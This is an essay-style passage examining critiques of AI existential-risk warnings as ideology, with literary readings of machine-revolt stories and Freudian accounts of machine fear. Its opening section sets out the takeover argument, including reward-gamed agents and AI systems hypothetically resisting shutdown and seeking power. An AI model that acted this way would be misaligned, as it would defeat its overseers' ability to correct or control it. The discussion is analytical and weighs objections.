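# Critiques of AI Existential-Risk Rhetoric as Ideology, and Psychoanalytic Readings of the Fear of Machines

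## What does it mean to call fear of AI an ideology?

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several large AI companies, have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their warning is part of a wider debate about *existential risk*, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some critics argue that the fear is really about something else, such as capitalism, lost status, guilt, death, religion or the companies' commercial interests. These critics variously draw on Marx, Freud, literary criticism, rhetoric and sociology, but they all treat the fear as a sign of something that the fearful do not openly say. Literary scholars call this a *symptomatic reading*. When the hidden thing is social or political, critics usually call the fear *ideology*.

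It is hard to judge that charge without knowing what the critics are reading, so the argument for the fear has to come first.

### The takeover argument

People who fear AI usually fear an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The argument begins with the idea that a system can become very good at reaching its goals without those goals becoming good, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, making a chess program stronger does not make it kinder. The argument does not depend on the machine being malicious or having feelings.

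Another concern is training. Developers reward a modern system for behaviour that looks right instead of writing its goals in line by line, and the reward can miss what they wanted. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes *visibly* unwatered and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a sensible reward can instil the wrong goal if pursuing that goal earns the reward in the training environment but not elsewhere. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and in a setting full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. These are toy cases, but the worry is that a far more capable system could pick up an unintended goal in the same way without its developers noticing.

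The argument that a wrong goal is dangerous relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for very different goals. Bostrom (2012), quoted by Thorstad, wrote that some means raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system that aims to cure cancer and one that aims to count grains of sand would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. So a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds the final step, that people could not expect to win that contest against a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks.

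The ideas behind the argument for AI existential risk predate the present AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. This gave the argument a reason to think AI could improve quickly. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro challenged the assumption that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom combined both ideas into a general theory and brought it to a large audience with *Superintelligence* (2014).

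In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which hundreds of people signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing advocates of the takeover argument, stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Objections that stay with the argument

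One can reject all this without explaining why people believe it. Thorstad does so by distinguishing the claims involved in the argument from instrumental convergence. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. The takeover argument requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for nearly everything a person wants. Most people still would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

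Some defenders have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), an agent chooses between a left room and a right room, each with several states, and permanent shutdown, which is a single state. If the agent values shutdown at 3, the best states on the left at 2 and the best on the right at 1, it shuts itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one right-hand state makes it go right instead. Turner and colleagues count such swaps and prove that, in this sense, "most" assignments of value favour the places with more options over shutdown.

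Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were reshuffled. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same method of counting, most agents should then choose the sheep-counting states, which gives anyone who finds that absurd a reason to distrust the method.

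This seems a real difficulty for using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's case against the informal argument is weaker, since part of it rests on GPT-4o, now an old chatbot, declining when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have little predictive use, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people were worried about to begin with.

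Whoever is right here, the dispute is about machines. The ideology critics are asking about the people who fear them.

### Three charges against one sentence

The French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word *ideology* in prison during the Terror as the name for a planned science of how ideas arise, and Napoleon later turned it into an insult for dreamers and windbags. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, tells this history and reprints a chapter from Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) that distinguishes the word's modern uses. In what Geuss calls the descriptive sense, an ideology is a group's beliefs, concepts, attitudes and rituals, so every human group has one. People who work on AI risk and their critics both have an ideology in this sense, and saying so is not a criticism of either.

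The critics use "ideology" in a harsher sense, to mean a kind of delusion. Geuss identifies three faults that might make a set of beliefs deserve the name. The beliefs may be unsupported or confused (an *epistemic* fault), they may help to uphold an oppressive social order (a *functional* fault), or they may have a tainted origin, such as motives the believers could not admit to themselves (a *genetic* fault). Each charge requires quite different evidence. The differences are easiest to see when all three charges are applied to the Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

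The simplest epistemic criticism is that nobody has good grounds for believing in the risk. To support it, a critic has to enter the technical debate, as Thorstad does. But Geuss also lists subtler mistakes, which are closer to what ideology critics have in mind. People may mistake a social activity for a natural process beyond their control, or one group's interest for everybody's. They may also overlook that holding a belief is helping to make it true, as when governments rush to build dangerous AI because each believes its rivals will.

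A critic could find the first of these mistakes in the Statement's wording, which refers to risk "from AI" without mentioning the people who build it. That observation is fair, but to establish a delusion, the critic would have to show that the signatories themselves think of AI as a natural force and that their case depends on it. Some plainly do not think this way. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers on the list, had signed an open letter two months earlier that asked AI developers to pause.

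The functional charge concerns the effects of the fear. A critic might hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, or that it advertises the product. (The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term *criti-hype* for criticism that both relies on and reinforces exaggerated claims about a technology.) Either claim needs evidence of causation, and coincidence is easy to mistake for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were growing louder. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings attracted the money, and they suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They add that even if the warnings did attract investment, present harms would not necessarily get less attention, since money can go to both problems.

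Even if a critic proved the effect, it would be odd to call the belief a delusion on that ground, because true beliefs can also serve harmful interests. Geuss sees the problem and answers that a belief counts as delusive here if its holders would give it up on learning its effect. That test fits the Statement badly, because someone who expects a real chance of human extinction, and then learns that saying so has raised a company's share price, will probably keep the belief and look for a better way to express it. It also matters which order the belief upholds. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, observe that some theorists reserve the word "ideology" for beliefs that support an existing order, while others extend it to beliefs that challenge one. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the most ambitious work of some very rich companies, so a critic who calls *their* book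 ideological needs to give a different account of whom it serves.

The genetic charge needs evidence about how people came to sign. Historians might trace the belief to a particular movement, or sociologists might show that it follows social position. Psychoanalytic critics look for projection (attributing one's own impulses to something else) or displacement (moving a feeling from its real object to a more tolerable one). For Geuss, an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief with extra care, but rejecting the belief on that ground alone is the genetic fallacy. He imagines someone who cultivates a virtuous habit out of narcissism, where the habit may be right even though the motive is bad.

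The origin of a belief exposes it as a delusion only if believers who acknowledged their motive for holding it could no longer see any reason to believe it. Geuss concedes that one might wonder whether such cases exist. A critic of the Statement would have to show that a signatory who honestly acknowledged such a motive would see no remaining reason to believe it. This is unlikely for most signatories, because the takeover argument is published and anyone can examine it.

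### The school of suspicion

Most critics of AI fear interpret it rather than work through Geuss's list. The justification for their kind of interpretation goes back to the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who grouped Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as the "school of suspicion". According to the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2005), Ricoeur meant thinkers who taught us to distrust our conscious understanding of ourselves and look for the causes beneath it. Marx looked for class interest behind respectable opinions, Nietzsche for resentment behind morality, and Freud for wishes behind dreams and symptoms.

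None of them was mainly accusing people of lying. Bernstein (2013), in *Ricœur's Freud*, quotes Ricoeur on "the lie of consciousness and consciousness as a lie". On this view, even sincere people can be wrong about what they fear, and their own testimony cannot settle the matter. AI researchers who insist that they really are afraid of AI therefore do little to persuade a critic of this school.

Literary scholars turned the attitude into a technique. Rita Felski, in *Suspicious Minds*, traces the technique partly to the Marxist models of symptomatic reading that Pierre Macherey and Fredric Jameson developed, and partly to Freudian schemes that critics applied by analogy to whole cultures, as in the phrase "the political unconscious". The reader looks for what a text leaves out, repeats or overstates, and explains it by a cause the author has not mentioned. A typical example is the Statement's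 omission of AI's builders.

Ricoeur paired suspicion with a second kind of interpretation, the recollection of meaning, in which the interpreter tries to recover what a symbol reveals. Bernstein agrees with him that each needs the other. Any side in a dispute can use suspicion. Climate-change sceptics use the same technique when they dismiss scientific data by pointing to hidden motives, as Felski (2015) mentions in *The Limits of Critique*, but the climate is still warming.

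Critics of an ideology usually live in the society they criticise, and Buchanan and Levinson ask how these critics can know that ideology hasn't distorted their own reading. One reply is that critics only apply ordinary standards of reasoning more strictly than other people do. Buchanan and Levinson find this unsatisfying because ideology may also have distorted those standards, or the facts to which critics apply them. A researcher who worries about AI can always turn the accusation around and diagnose the critic's calm as denial.

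### Arguments, believers and public language

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the argument that AI could take over, the people who believe it, and the language they use to warn the public. The Statement's signatories, for example, include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, more than a hundred professors of AI, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, whose motives can't be inferred from those of an executive. The argument could be sound even if a company quotes the Statement cynically in its lobbying, or bad even if everyone who makes it is sincere.

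Careful writers say whether they are criticising a text, an argument or the people who believe it. Felski studies "rhetorical personae rather than historical persons", meaning that she analyses the voice in a text without diagnosing its writer. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct arguments with little concern for who endorses them. In public debate, people confuse these targets. Swoboda and colleagues report that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticises the believers, saying that the people who warn of AI are the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. If she is right, that is a good reason to give less weight to their word, though it has no bearing on whether power is useful for most goals. Their credibility matters because most of the public has little else to go on.

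Thorstad has made both kinds of argument. Besides his paper on instrumental convergence, he wrote a 2024 blog post, discussed by Swoboda and colleagues, arguing that technology companies use talk of existential risk to appear safety-minded and to deflect attention from the harm they do now. The post could be right even if the paper is wrong, because companies can use a true warning this way as well as a false one.

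## What did stories of machine revolt stand for?

Literary critics were reading stories about rebellious creations as symptoms decades before the Statement on AI Risk. They usually start from the idea that a monster represents a conflict within society, so readers can feel the fear the conflict arouses without recognising its source. If the people who warn about AI took their scenario from such stories, they may have taken the hidden conflict with it.

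That suspicion combines a claim about literature, that the stories were really about class or slavery, with a claim about history, that the first scientists to predict a machine takeover got the idea from novels and had no other grounds for it. Critics can argue over the first claim, but readers can check the second against what those scientists wrote.

### Frankenstein's creature as the working class

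In *The Dialectic of Fear*, the literary scholar Franco Moretti (1982) reads the vampire in Bram Stoker's *Dracula* as capital, which has to keep growing, and the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as the industrial working class. In Shelley's novel, the scientist Victor Frankenstein assembles a man from parts of corpses, brings him to life and recoils from him in horror. The creature later kills Frankenstein's brother, best friend and wife.

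Some of the evidence for this reading is plain in the text. The creature has no name of his own, and people know him only by his maker's, as one speaks of "a Ford worker". He is manufactured out of many people. Frankenstein finds the work disgusting but cannot stop, and as soon as the creature lives, Frankenstein fears him as something stronger than himself that he can't get rid of. Moretti compares this to Marx's account, in which capital needs the workers who will one day bury it.

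The creature's demands also fit this reading. He promises to be "mild and docile" if Frankenstein treats him decently. He wants a place among human beings and, when they reject him, a companion as ugly as himself. Frankenstein destroys the half-made companion because the pair might have children and spread "a race of devils" over the earth. For Moretti, this phrase hides the politics by turning a being that one man made, for his own reasons, into a race that people can hate by instinct. Frankenstein becomes the champion of the human species, and readers stop asking what he owes to the person he made. Critics of AI warnings similarly complain that the word "humanity" puts the owner of an AI company and the workers it replaces on the same side.

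Other parts of the novel fit his reading badly, and Moretti lists several himself. Frankenstein expects no profit from the creature and has no work for him to do, and the novel contains no factories. Moretti argues that Shelley wanted to wish the working class away and therefore had to remove capital too. This is ingenious, but it means that his reading would be supported whether or not the novel contained a factory. He treats the creature's looks similarly. Frankenstein says he chose beautiful features, and Moretti calls this a lie, because on his reading Frankenstein must have wanted a monster all along. He also takes the creature's limbs to be those of the poor, though Shelley mentions only charnel houses, a dissecting room and a slaughterhouse.

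The creature's lack of a name, his manufacture and the refusal of his reasonable request fit Moretti's class reading without further explanation. But they also fit any other conflict between a maker and a dependant he disowns, such as one of race or one between parent and child. Halberstam objects in *Making Monsters* that Moretti notices the racial language but then treats it as a matter of class, missing "the potentiality of any one form of othering to become another".

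Moretti thinks horror authors produce such disguises spontaneously, so he doesn't claim that Shelley deliberately encoded a message. He argues that a monster has to express a fear and hide it at the same time, because otherwise readers would either know what frightened them or not be frightened at all. Horror differs from other literature, in his view, because its characters physically meet the metaphor. As he puts it, "A metaphor gets up and walks." He also grants that a monster combines fears with several different causes, and he turns to psychoanalysis for the sexual ones. A critic who uses his method to find one meaning in a monster therefore hasn't ruled out the others.

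Moretti adds that this kind of fiction frightens people in order to reassure them. The explorer Walton, who hears Frankenstein's story, gives up his dangerous expedition and sails home to his family. This part of the account applies poorly to AI, because people who call for a ban on superintelligence don't leave their audience reassured.

### Robots as cheap labour, robots as slaves

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) is much easier to interpret. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. *Orga is not Mecha*, Teresa Heffernan's 2023 study of how the AI field reads fiction, recounts the plot. Old Rossum tries to make human beings in order to "scientifically dethrone God", but produces only short-lived monstrosities. Young Rossum, an engineer, wants "the cheapest labour", so he leaves out everything human that does not help with work. An essay in the left-wing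 magazine Red Wedge connects this to Taylorism, an early theory of management that aimed to streamline work and get the most out of each worker. The resulting robots are made of living tissue rather than machinery, and have enormous intelligence but no soul.

The factory's director promises that the robots will end poverty and work. Instead the owners grow rich and powerful, workers lose their jobs, and governments use robots as soldiers. Finally the robots rise up and slaughter the human race.

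The characters in Čapek's *R.U.R.* talk openly about costs and profits, so a critic can find the play's economic theme without a theory of the unconscious. This makes the play better evidence than *Frankenstein* that a story of machine revolt can be about labour, but worse evidence that the fear of machines conceals anything, because Čapek's audience could see what he was attacking.

In a related reading, Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels with the long history of slave revolts. She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving a machine muscles raises no great moral problem, but giving it a mind does, and if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

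The theme is much older than industry. The artificial slave appears throughout *AI Narratives*, the collection that includes Dihal's chapter, according to Resenha Crítica's review of the book. The medievalist E. R. Truitt, for example, finds medieval Latin texts in which artificial beings spy, guard boundaries and serve the powerful. Despina Kakoudaki's *Anatomy of a Robot* follows artificial people from ancient myths to modern films and makes "The Mechanical Slave" one of its four main themes. In *We, Robot* (2014), an American University article about her book, she calls the topic "perennially new" although it is among the oldest. If the theme is that old, the industrial working class cannot be the only source of these stories, even if Moretti is right about 1818.

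*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys some 300 works, both fictional and factual, and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. One pair is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will turn on its owners. A master's guilty conscience could explain this pairing, but so could the simpler idea that a servant strong enough to dominate its master's enemies can also dominate its master.

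Whether an uprising is frightening depends on whom the audience identifies with. Charles Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, hears a celebration in "Clear", a 1983 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron in which the machines take over and erase everything human.

The modern takeover argument doesn't depend on the machine having a grievance, as a story of slave revolt does. In that argument, a system that counts grains of sand would resist shutdown however kindly its owners had treated it. Dihal can therefore be right about *Blade Runner* without having explained why researchers worry.

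The slave reading applies better to the researchers' vocabulary. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people do, and I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made a similar prediction. Turing, as quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), imagined keeping the machines "in a subservient position" by cutting their power at strategic moments. Good hoped that his machine would be "docile". These are a master's words, and people who use them can easily forget to ask Dihal's question, whether a thinking machine might have a just complaint.

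### From Butler's joke to Turing and Good

Heffernan says that the source of Turing's and Good's speculations "is fiction not science", and that they took literally what a Victorian satirist had meant as a joke.

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the satirist Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that machines were evolving, with usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays among animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that machines would treat us well because they would need us to feed and repair them.

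In Butler's letter, machines take over without a revolt, because people pursue their own interests until they can no longer do without them. Butler wrote that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them", which was a fair description of a cotton mill in 1863 and fits Moretti's reading. He ended the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

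He expanded the letter into the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. Some reviewers thought that Butler was mocking Darwin, but he denied it in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the machine takeover an "obviously absurd theory" that he had worked out "for mere fun", and said that he had aimed it at *The Analogy of Religion*, by the eighteenth-century theologian Joseph Butler. Samuel Butler wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. The *Preface to Second Edition*, published that summer, describes the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

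Heffernan is right about what Butler intended, though Butler did take one idea about machines seriously. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he recalled that a second article, written from a different point of view, had led him to a theory he believed "quite sound". That theory, which became the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, had nothing to do with machines taking over.

Turing listed *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence and mentioned it again in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Once machines had begun to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's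 'Erewhon'". Good named no novel in the passage that Heffernan quotes, but he found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to control such a machine, and he added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Heffernan objects that fiction works through figures of speech and makes no claim to fact. When readers take it literally, she argues, it hardens into a myth that serves a ruling elite. (She also thinks that the fear of rogue machines displaces guilt about the damage the AI industry does, which is a psychoanalytic claim and needs its own evidence.)

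### Taking the novel away

Citing a novel doesn't make a prediction fictional. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Whether Szilard's idea was correct depended on how neutrons behave. We can test Heffernan's claim by removing the fiction from Turing's and Good's reasoning and examining what remains.

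Heffernan's quotation from Good's 1965 paper starts just after the sentence containing Good's argument about machines designing better machines. Without that sentence, Good seems to be repeating the plot of a story.

Three years earlier, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) had set out the steps at greater length. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He estimated that the human cortex has ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, and that electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons. His notes cite research on learning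 programs and artificial neural networks but no novels.

In the 1965 paper, Good responds to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains by having children. Good argues that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build one that far surpassed any human for about double the cost. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat reports that Good, in a 1996 interview, traced this line of thinking to his study of artificial neural networks, including the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns.

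This doesn't make Good a reliable forecaster. He guessed that it would all happen in 1978, and he hardly explained why a Newton should cost so little more than an ordinary baby. But these are faults in a rough engineering estimate, and readers can find them by examining the engineering.

Good came to fear intelligent machines late in life. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. It was only in 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He reasoned that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines, which is a political judgement that a person could reach without reading fiction.

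Turing had his own reasons for thinking that machines would overtake us. Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, that Turing's 1951 talk describes how computers might learn and improve. But machines could become cleverer than us without taking control, and in this passage Turing offers little besides Butler's name to support the claim that they would take control. Heffernan's criticism is therefore strongest here. Omohundro and Bostrom later tried to supply the missing argument with their work on drives and instrumental convergence. Their arguments may fail, but critics can't show that by pointing to *Erewhon*.

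Butler's warning about analogies still has some use. Heffernan quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His point resembles Butler's comparison with horses and dogs. Anyone who relies on such an analogy needs to explain why machines should resemble animals in the relevant way.

Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, extends the complaint from two mathematicians to the whole field. He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can supply valid forecasts, because it is drama written for a popular audience. He also thinks it draws engineers to certain ideas, whether or not they are sound, at the expense of alternatives. That seems likely enough, and it would help explain why some dangers have received more attention than others, though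 it wouldn't show that any of them is unreal.

Grba is less convincing on the arguments themselves. The takeover argument treats power as a means to whatever goal the software has, so he misses the point when he says he sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its "ultimate purpose". A page earlier, he describes the worry correctly: the danger is supposed to come from crude optimisation, not from a will to power. He also complains that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible paths.

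Grba and Heffernan have a better objection about evidence. Heffernan contrasts AI forecasts with climate science, which has decades of measurements behind it, and Grba says that scholars of existential risk would rather study AI than calamities with plentiful data. Turing and Good were reasoning about machines that nobody had built, which is a good reason to treat their conclusions as tentative, regardless of what Butler wrote.

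Fiction may help people to examine such conclusions. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) acknowledges that apocalyptic stories can undermine confidence in useful technology, but suggests that they also help the public to reason about a scenario. People can then dismiss an unfounded fear, or fairly consider one that had seemed too far-fetched. The same article observes that stories about AI "are often not only about AI", which implies that they are still partly about AI. *R.U.R.* is about cheap labour, but also about people who manufacture enormously intelligent workers, give them weapons and assume that they will go on taking orders.

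## What do Freudian readings say people fear in machines?

Moretti used psychoanalysis to explain the sexual fears in horror stories, and several writers on AI have similarly drawn on Freud and his contemporaries to explain the fear of machines. They agree that people who fear a machine are mistaken about the source of their fear. But they disagree about the real source, and therefore about who is likely to be most afraid of AI and what would calm them. For example, we would expect AI engineers to be fairly relaxed if people fear machines because they can't tell whether machines are alive, but to be among the most frightened if the cause is guilt about the AI industry.

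### Doubt about what is alive

The *uncanny* is the dread people feel at something both familiar and strange. Freud made the term famous, but the German psychiatrist Jentsch (1906) had already applied it to machines in *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*. He traced the feeling to uncertainty, above all "doubt as to whether an apparently living being really is animate", or whether a lifeless thing might be alive. A small doll that closes its eyes bothers hardly anyone, but a life-size automaton that blows a trumpet makes many people uneasy, especially if it is well made. Someone who had never seen a locomotive and met one at night might mistake its regular puffing for breath.

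Jentsch thought that people cause some of this fear themselves, by assuming that things have minds like their own and then becoming frightened of the minds they have imagined. This is projection, and it recurs in nearly every later account of machine fear.

In Jentsch's most useful example, a traveller in an ancient forest sits down on a tree trunk, and the trunk begins to move because it is a giant snake. The terror of the uncanny lasts only while the traveller doesn't know what is moving. Once he recognises the snake, he feels "concern for one's freedom from personal harm" instead. So for Jentsch the uncanny and the sense of danger are separate feelings, and the second may be accurate. A person who has stopped finding chatbots eerie could still have good reason to worry about them.

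Jentsch also expected the uncanny feeling to fade with knowledge. He wrote that epileptic fits seem demonic to many onlookers but rarely to doctors and nurses, who have seen them before and know roughly what is going on. By the same reasoning, the people who build AI should find it less uncanny than anyone else does. Yet Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to develop modern neural networks, are among the best-known people warning about it. They are probably feeling something other than the uncanny, because they talk about losing control of a capable system, which is closer to fearing a danger than to being unsure what something is. Their expertise may also not be the kind Jentsch had in mind, since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at its answers.

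In *The Uncanny* (1919), Freud rejected Jentsch's explanation that uncertainty makes things uncanny. He tested it on E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sand-Man", in which a student, Nathaniel, falls in love with a beautiful girl, Olympia, who turns out to be clockwork. (Spassova's *Freud and Jentsch Read Hoffmann's Uncanny Automata*, from 2022, connects Jentsch with a different Hoffmann story.) Freud attributed what is frightening in Nathaniel's story to the Sand-Man, not the doll. The Sand-Man tears out children's eyes, and Nathaniel recognises him first in a lawyer and later in a travelling optician. Readers know by the end that all three are the same person, but the story is still just as uncanny, so Freud concluded that uncertainty "has nothing to do with the effect". He interpreted the fear of losing one's eyes as a substitute for the fear of being castrated by one's father. More generally,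 he thought the uncanny was something long familiar that people had hidden from themselves and that had come back.

Living dolls were harder for Freud to explain. He observed that children aren't afraid of their dolls coming to life and may even want them to. One of his patients still believed at eight that her dolls would come to life if she stared at them hard enough. Freud admitted that this looked like a contradiction, and he eventually distinguished two kinds of uncanny feeling. One comes from repressed complexes such as the fear of castration. The other arises when a belief that adults think they have outgrown, such as the belief that objects have minds, suddenly seems as if it might be true. But an adult who half believes this is uncertain, and uncertainty was roughly Jentsch's original explanation of the uncanny. Roy Sellars, who translated Jentsch's essay, remarks that the uncertainty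 Freud tried to expel recurs throughout Freud's own essay.

The outgrown childhood belief that toys are alive explains unease about chatbots better than the fear of castration does, because a program that answers in fluent sentences tempts people to believe the same of a computer. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025), an article on AI in psychotherapy, attributes the "creepiness" of such programs to unconscious discomfort with things that imitate intentions without any feeling behind them. Spassova connects the uncanny with robots that look almost human, which psychologists have since studied in experiments.

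The uncanny doesn't fully explain why people fear an AI takeover, though, because the system in the takeover argument needs no face or voice. If the uncanny were behind the fear, people who accept the argument should become less afraid on hearing that the superintelligence will look like a warehouse full of servers and won't speak, and there is no reason to think they would.

### A blow to human pride

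A second explanation concerns status. In psychoanalysis, *narcissism* means love directed at oneself. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1917) argued that humanity as a whole is narcissistic, and that science had wounded this self-love three times. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people were descended from animals. Psychoanalysis taught that much of the mind is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house". Freud thought this third wound was the most painful.

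Writers who apply this to AI tend to leave out that Freud was trying to explain why people wouldn't believe him. He opens the essay by saying that the difficulty with psychoanalysis lies in people's feelings, not their understanding, and near the end he says it is no wonder that the wounded ego "obstinately refuses to believe in it". He doesn't describe anyone as being afraid of Copernicus. If Freud was right, we should expect people's first response to a blow to human intelligence to be denial that it has happened.

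The historian Bruce Mazlish extended the series to machines in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). Copernicus had removed a supposed gap between humanity and the cosmos, Darwin one between humanity and the animals, and Freud one between humanity and its own unconscious. Mazlish thought the gap between people and machines would go next. According to Publishers Weekly's 1993 review, he held that people differ from machines only in degree, and imagined computerised robots and increasingly mechanical humans both becoming new species. Kirkus Reviews accepted that people and machines had shaped each other over time, but thought the claim that they share one nature was "destined to remain a metaphor". That objection has less force now that machines write essays and hold conversations, although acting like a person is still not the same as having a person's nature.

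Many writers have since called AI the fourth blow, but they have begun to differ about what it harms. In *Who Are You, AI?*, Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr describe a metaphysical humiliation that affects human claims to reason, freedom and moral standing. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Hinton, focus on intelligence, because people can no longer assume that they are at the top. They expect two reactions. Some people will go into denial, insisting that AI is a mere tool and that real understanding remains human. Others will fall into "catastrophic projection", imagining AI as a rival agent and projecting onto it their own fears of dependency and lost control. Both groups protect their pride by "either trivializing the challenger or demonizing it".

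This is consistent with Freud, but it makes the wound a poor explanation of fear in particular. The same injury is supposed to produce both the person who calls a language model glorified autocomplete and the person who expects it to kill everyone. Something else must determine which response a person has, and that would be the real explanation of the fear. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton calls AI a "Copernican Trauma" and sorts an even wider range of responses into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He puts extinction warnings under depression and attempts at regulation under bargaining. Hardly any opinion about AI falls outside this scheme, which Bratton correctly describes as "mere typology" and not a diagnosis.

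The theory does make one prediction that the takeover argument doesn't. Pride suffers when somebody is surpassed, whether or not they are in danger, so a machine that outclassed people and threatened nobody ought to hurt just as much. Chess is a small test. Computers have played better than any human for decades, and people go on playing chess without much dread of the programs. (Chess may of course matter too little to most people's self-respect for this to settle anything.)

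It's also unclear how much the first three blows hurt. In *Artificial intelligence as the fourth great blow to human narcissism*, the psychoanalyst Barnaby Barratt points out that people still see the sun rise and still feel superior to the animals at the zoo. He writes that the idea that anyone's self-love depends on the standing of the species is "obviously Freud's fantasy". In Worldcrunch's *AI on the Couch*, the theologian Antje Jackelén thinks that humanity has coped rather well so far.

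Barratt nevertheless expects the fourth blow to be far worse than the others, partly because he thinks AI may well cause human extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive. He bases this on the speed of AI progress and on AI experts' estimates, not on Freud. AI could therefore wound human pride and also be a real danger, so Hinton is consistent in having put his name to both a paper about that wound and the Statement on AI Risk.

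### The machine that persecutes

Some people with schizophrenia believe that a distant machine is controlling them. In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk (1919) collected patients' descriptions of this machine. They described boxes, cranks, wires and batteries, but could never quite explain how it worked. They said it showed them pictures, put thoughts into their heads or removed them, and caused sexual sensations and rashes. They believed it was operated by enemies, who as far as Tausk knew were always men, and most often doctors who had treated the patient.

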